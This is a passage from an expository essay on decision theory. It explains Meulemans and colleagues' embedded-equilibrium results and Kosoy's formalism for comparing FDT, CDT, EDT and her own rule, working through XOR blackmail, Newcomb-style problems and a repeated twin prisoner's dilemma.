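They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cares only about the current round. The two agents are in fact identical but don't know it. Each starts with a probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that somebody picked the other's policy independently. Let m be the probability that an independently chosen policy would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defections:

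Probability that the other is a copy = α / (α + (1 − α) × m)

Each agent cooperates once this exceeds 50%. At first m is 1, so agents who think there is a 10% chance that they are playing a copy begin by defecting. As they continue to match each other, m falls. Once it is below one ninth, they switch permanently to cooperating. But if 20% of policies would defect forever against a defector, m never falls below 20%, so the agents never cooperate. They would eventually cooperate only if they started with α above one sixth.

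The result therefore depends on the agents' initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents.

Their main theorem for repeated games rests on two assumptions:

- **Grain of truth:** each agent gives some positive probability to the universe it is really in, including its own behaviour and that of the other agents.
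- **Grain of uncertainty:** each agent gives some positive probability to every possible history and action, so it never becomes certain of what it will do.

If every agent can see what the others have done and always chooses the best policy according to its own beliefs, the agents get arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this state, each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The first assumption is hard to meet because the agents must form beliefs about each other's beliefs, but suitable predictors provably exist, at least for idealised agents.

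An "embedded equilibrium" is more demanding. All agents must use the same method to work out what a different action would imply about the others, and each must follow the best policy according to that method. In the second theorem, agents who also start with identical beliefs end up behaving almost exactly as they would in an approximate embedded equilibrium.

In a single round against a twin, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. If both agents are sure to cooperate, neither can condition on defecting, because defection has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore consider beliefs in which both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and let ε shrink to zero. Under these beliefs, each agent expects the other to defect if it does. But one could equally start with beliefs in which, with probability ε, only one of them defects. In the limit,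 each agent would then expect its twin to cooperate even if it defected, and would do better to defect. So the choice between keeping "we will do the same thing" and keeping "my twin will cooperate" still arises, even though this theory doesn't involve erasing information. In the repeated game, the agents' initial beliefs determine that choice.

Neither theorem requires the game to be fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but both guarantee less than optimality. Mutual defection can also be an equilibrium. In more general environments, where agents may not know what each action would earn, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that any change to its behaviour would be disastrous, and so never do anything that could correct that belief. These agents also update on what they observe, so in a one-off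 case of XOR blackmail they would presumably pay, as EDT does.

### Kosoy's common formalism

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, devised a formalism that describes several decision theories in the same terms. Each problem has a set of outcomes, a set of policies and a loss L(x) for each outcome x. It also specifies which outcomes are consistent with each policy. An outcome is consistent with a policy if the agent in that outcome does what the policy prescribes.

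FDT needs one more ingredient, a map K that gives a probability distribution over outcomes for each policy. K(x | π) is the probability that x would happen if the agent's policy were π, so K contains all the logical counterfactuals. The agent picks the policy with the lowest expected loss:

FDT: loss of π = Σ K(x | π) · L(x)

CDT has the same form, but its map must give an outcome the same probability under any two policies that are both consistent with that outcome. EDT conditions on the agent's beliefs about its own policy.

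Kosoy's own rule, "disambiguative decision theory", doesn't need a separate distribution for each policy. It uses a single set Θ of possible ways of assigning weights to outcomes. For each policy, the agent ignores outcomes that are inconsistent with it and assumes the worst about the rest:

Kosoy's rule: loss of π = the largest value, over all θ in Θ, of Σ θ(x) · L(x), summing only over outcomes consistent with π

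In XOR blackmail, Θ contains one distribution for a predictor that expects the homeowner to pay, another for one that expects her to refuse, and mixtures of the two. Her expected losses are:

| Her policy | If the predictor expects payment | If the predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10,990 | $0 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The $0 covers two cases in which the predictor expects her to refuse. There is a 99% chance that she has no termites, gets no letter and loses nothing. In the remaining 1%, she has termites, gets the letter and refuses. Refusing is inconsistent with a policy of paying, so the rule leaves this case out, which has the same effect as giving it a loss of zero. Wrong predictions therefore never look like the worst case, so the agent plans for a correct one and refuses, as FDT recommends.

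The agent only has to believe that the predictor has predicted some policy and won't turn out to be wrong. She never has to suppose that her program returns something it doesn't. Her belief still includes the link between choice and prediction that FDT represents with an arrow, but as an ordinary hypothesis about the world, which an agent could learn from experience. She also doesn't have to erase anything she knows, although the rule leaves some outcomes out of the calculation and has her choose a policy before taking her observations into account.

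One drawback is that adding the same amount to the loss of every outcome can change which policy is best, because the rule treats contradictions as having zero loss. This doesn't happen with the other theories. Kosoy describes an idealised version that avoids the problem, but thinks agents could not learn with it, because a tiny change in a probability can abruptly change what it recommends.

### What Kosoy's rule guarantees

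Kosoy's main theorem covers stable problems. A problem is stable if it has a best policy π* such that any other policy is also a best policy if it never leads to a situation where the two would act differently. When a stable problem repeats enough times, Kosoy's rule and FDT recommend the same policies.

A game with three buttons shows what this adds to CDT and EDT. A predictor tosses a coin and shows the agent the result. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to press any of the three after the other result, she expects $1.33 from A or B, so under CDT or EDT she presses C. Under FDT, she adopts a policy of always pressing A, or always pressing B, and gets $4. Kosoy's rule also gets her $4 if the game is repeated enough times.

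Stable problems are a narrower class than fair ones, even when fairness means that the outcome depends only on the agent's policy. The transparent Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor is fair in this sense but not stable, because a two-boxer never sees the million and so never does anything inconsistent with the best policy.

Kosoy does not consider this a serious loss. A real agent is never completely certain which problem it faces, and if it sees something that should be impossible, it ought to conclude that it is in a different problem. Occasional noise also removes the difficulty, though slowly. If the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it expects the agent to take both, the chance that the agent still hasn't seen a full box is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. Noise therefore does little for an agent that faces the boxes only once.

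So far, only a simple version of this approach exists as a working program. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built handles problems with finitely many outcomes in which only what the agent has learned carries over between rounds.

Kosoy considers FDT ill-defined, so it may seem odd to judge a rule by whether it agrees with FDT. Kosoy therefore offers a different standard, which a rule meets if its agents would gain nothing by committing to a policy in advance. CDT agents would gain from this in Newcomb's problem, and EDT agents would in XOR blackmail. Agents who follow the idealised version of Kosoy's rule would never gain in problems where the outcome doesn't depend on what they would do in situations that have no chance of arising. This standard requires no logical counterfactuals, because making a commitment is an ordinary act with ordinary consequences. Schwarz could accept the result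 and still reject the standard, as he does in the case of blackmail.
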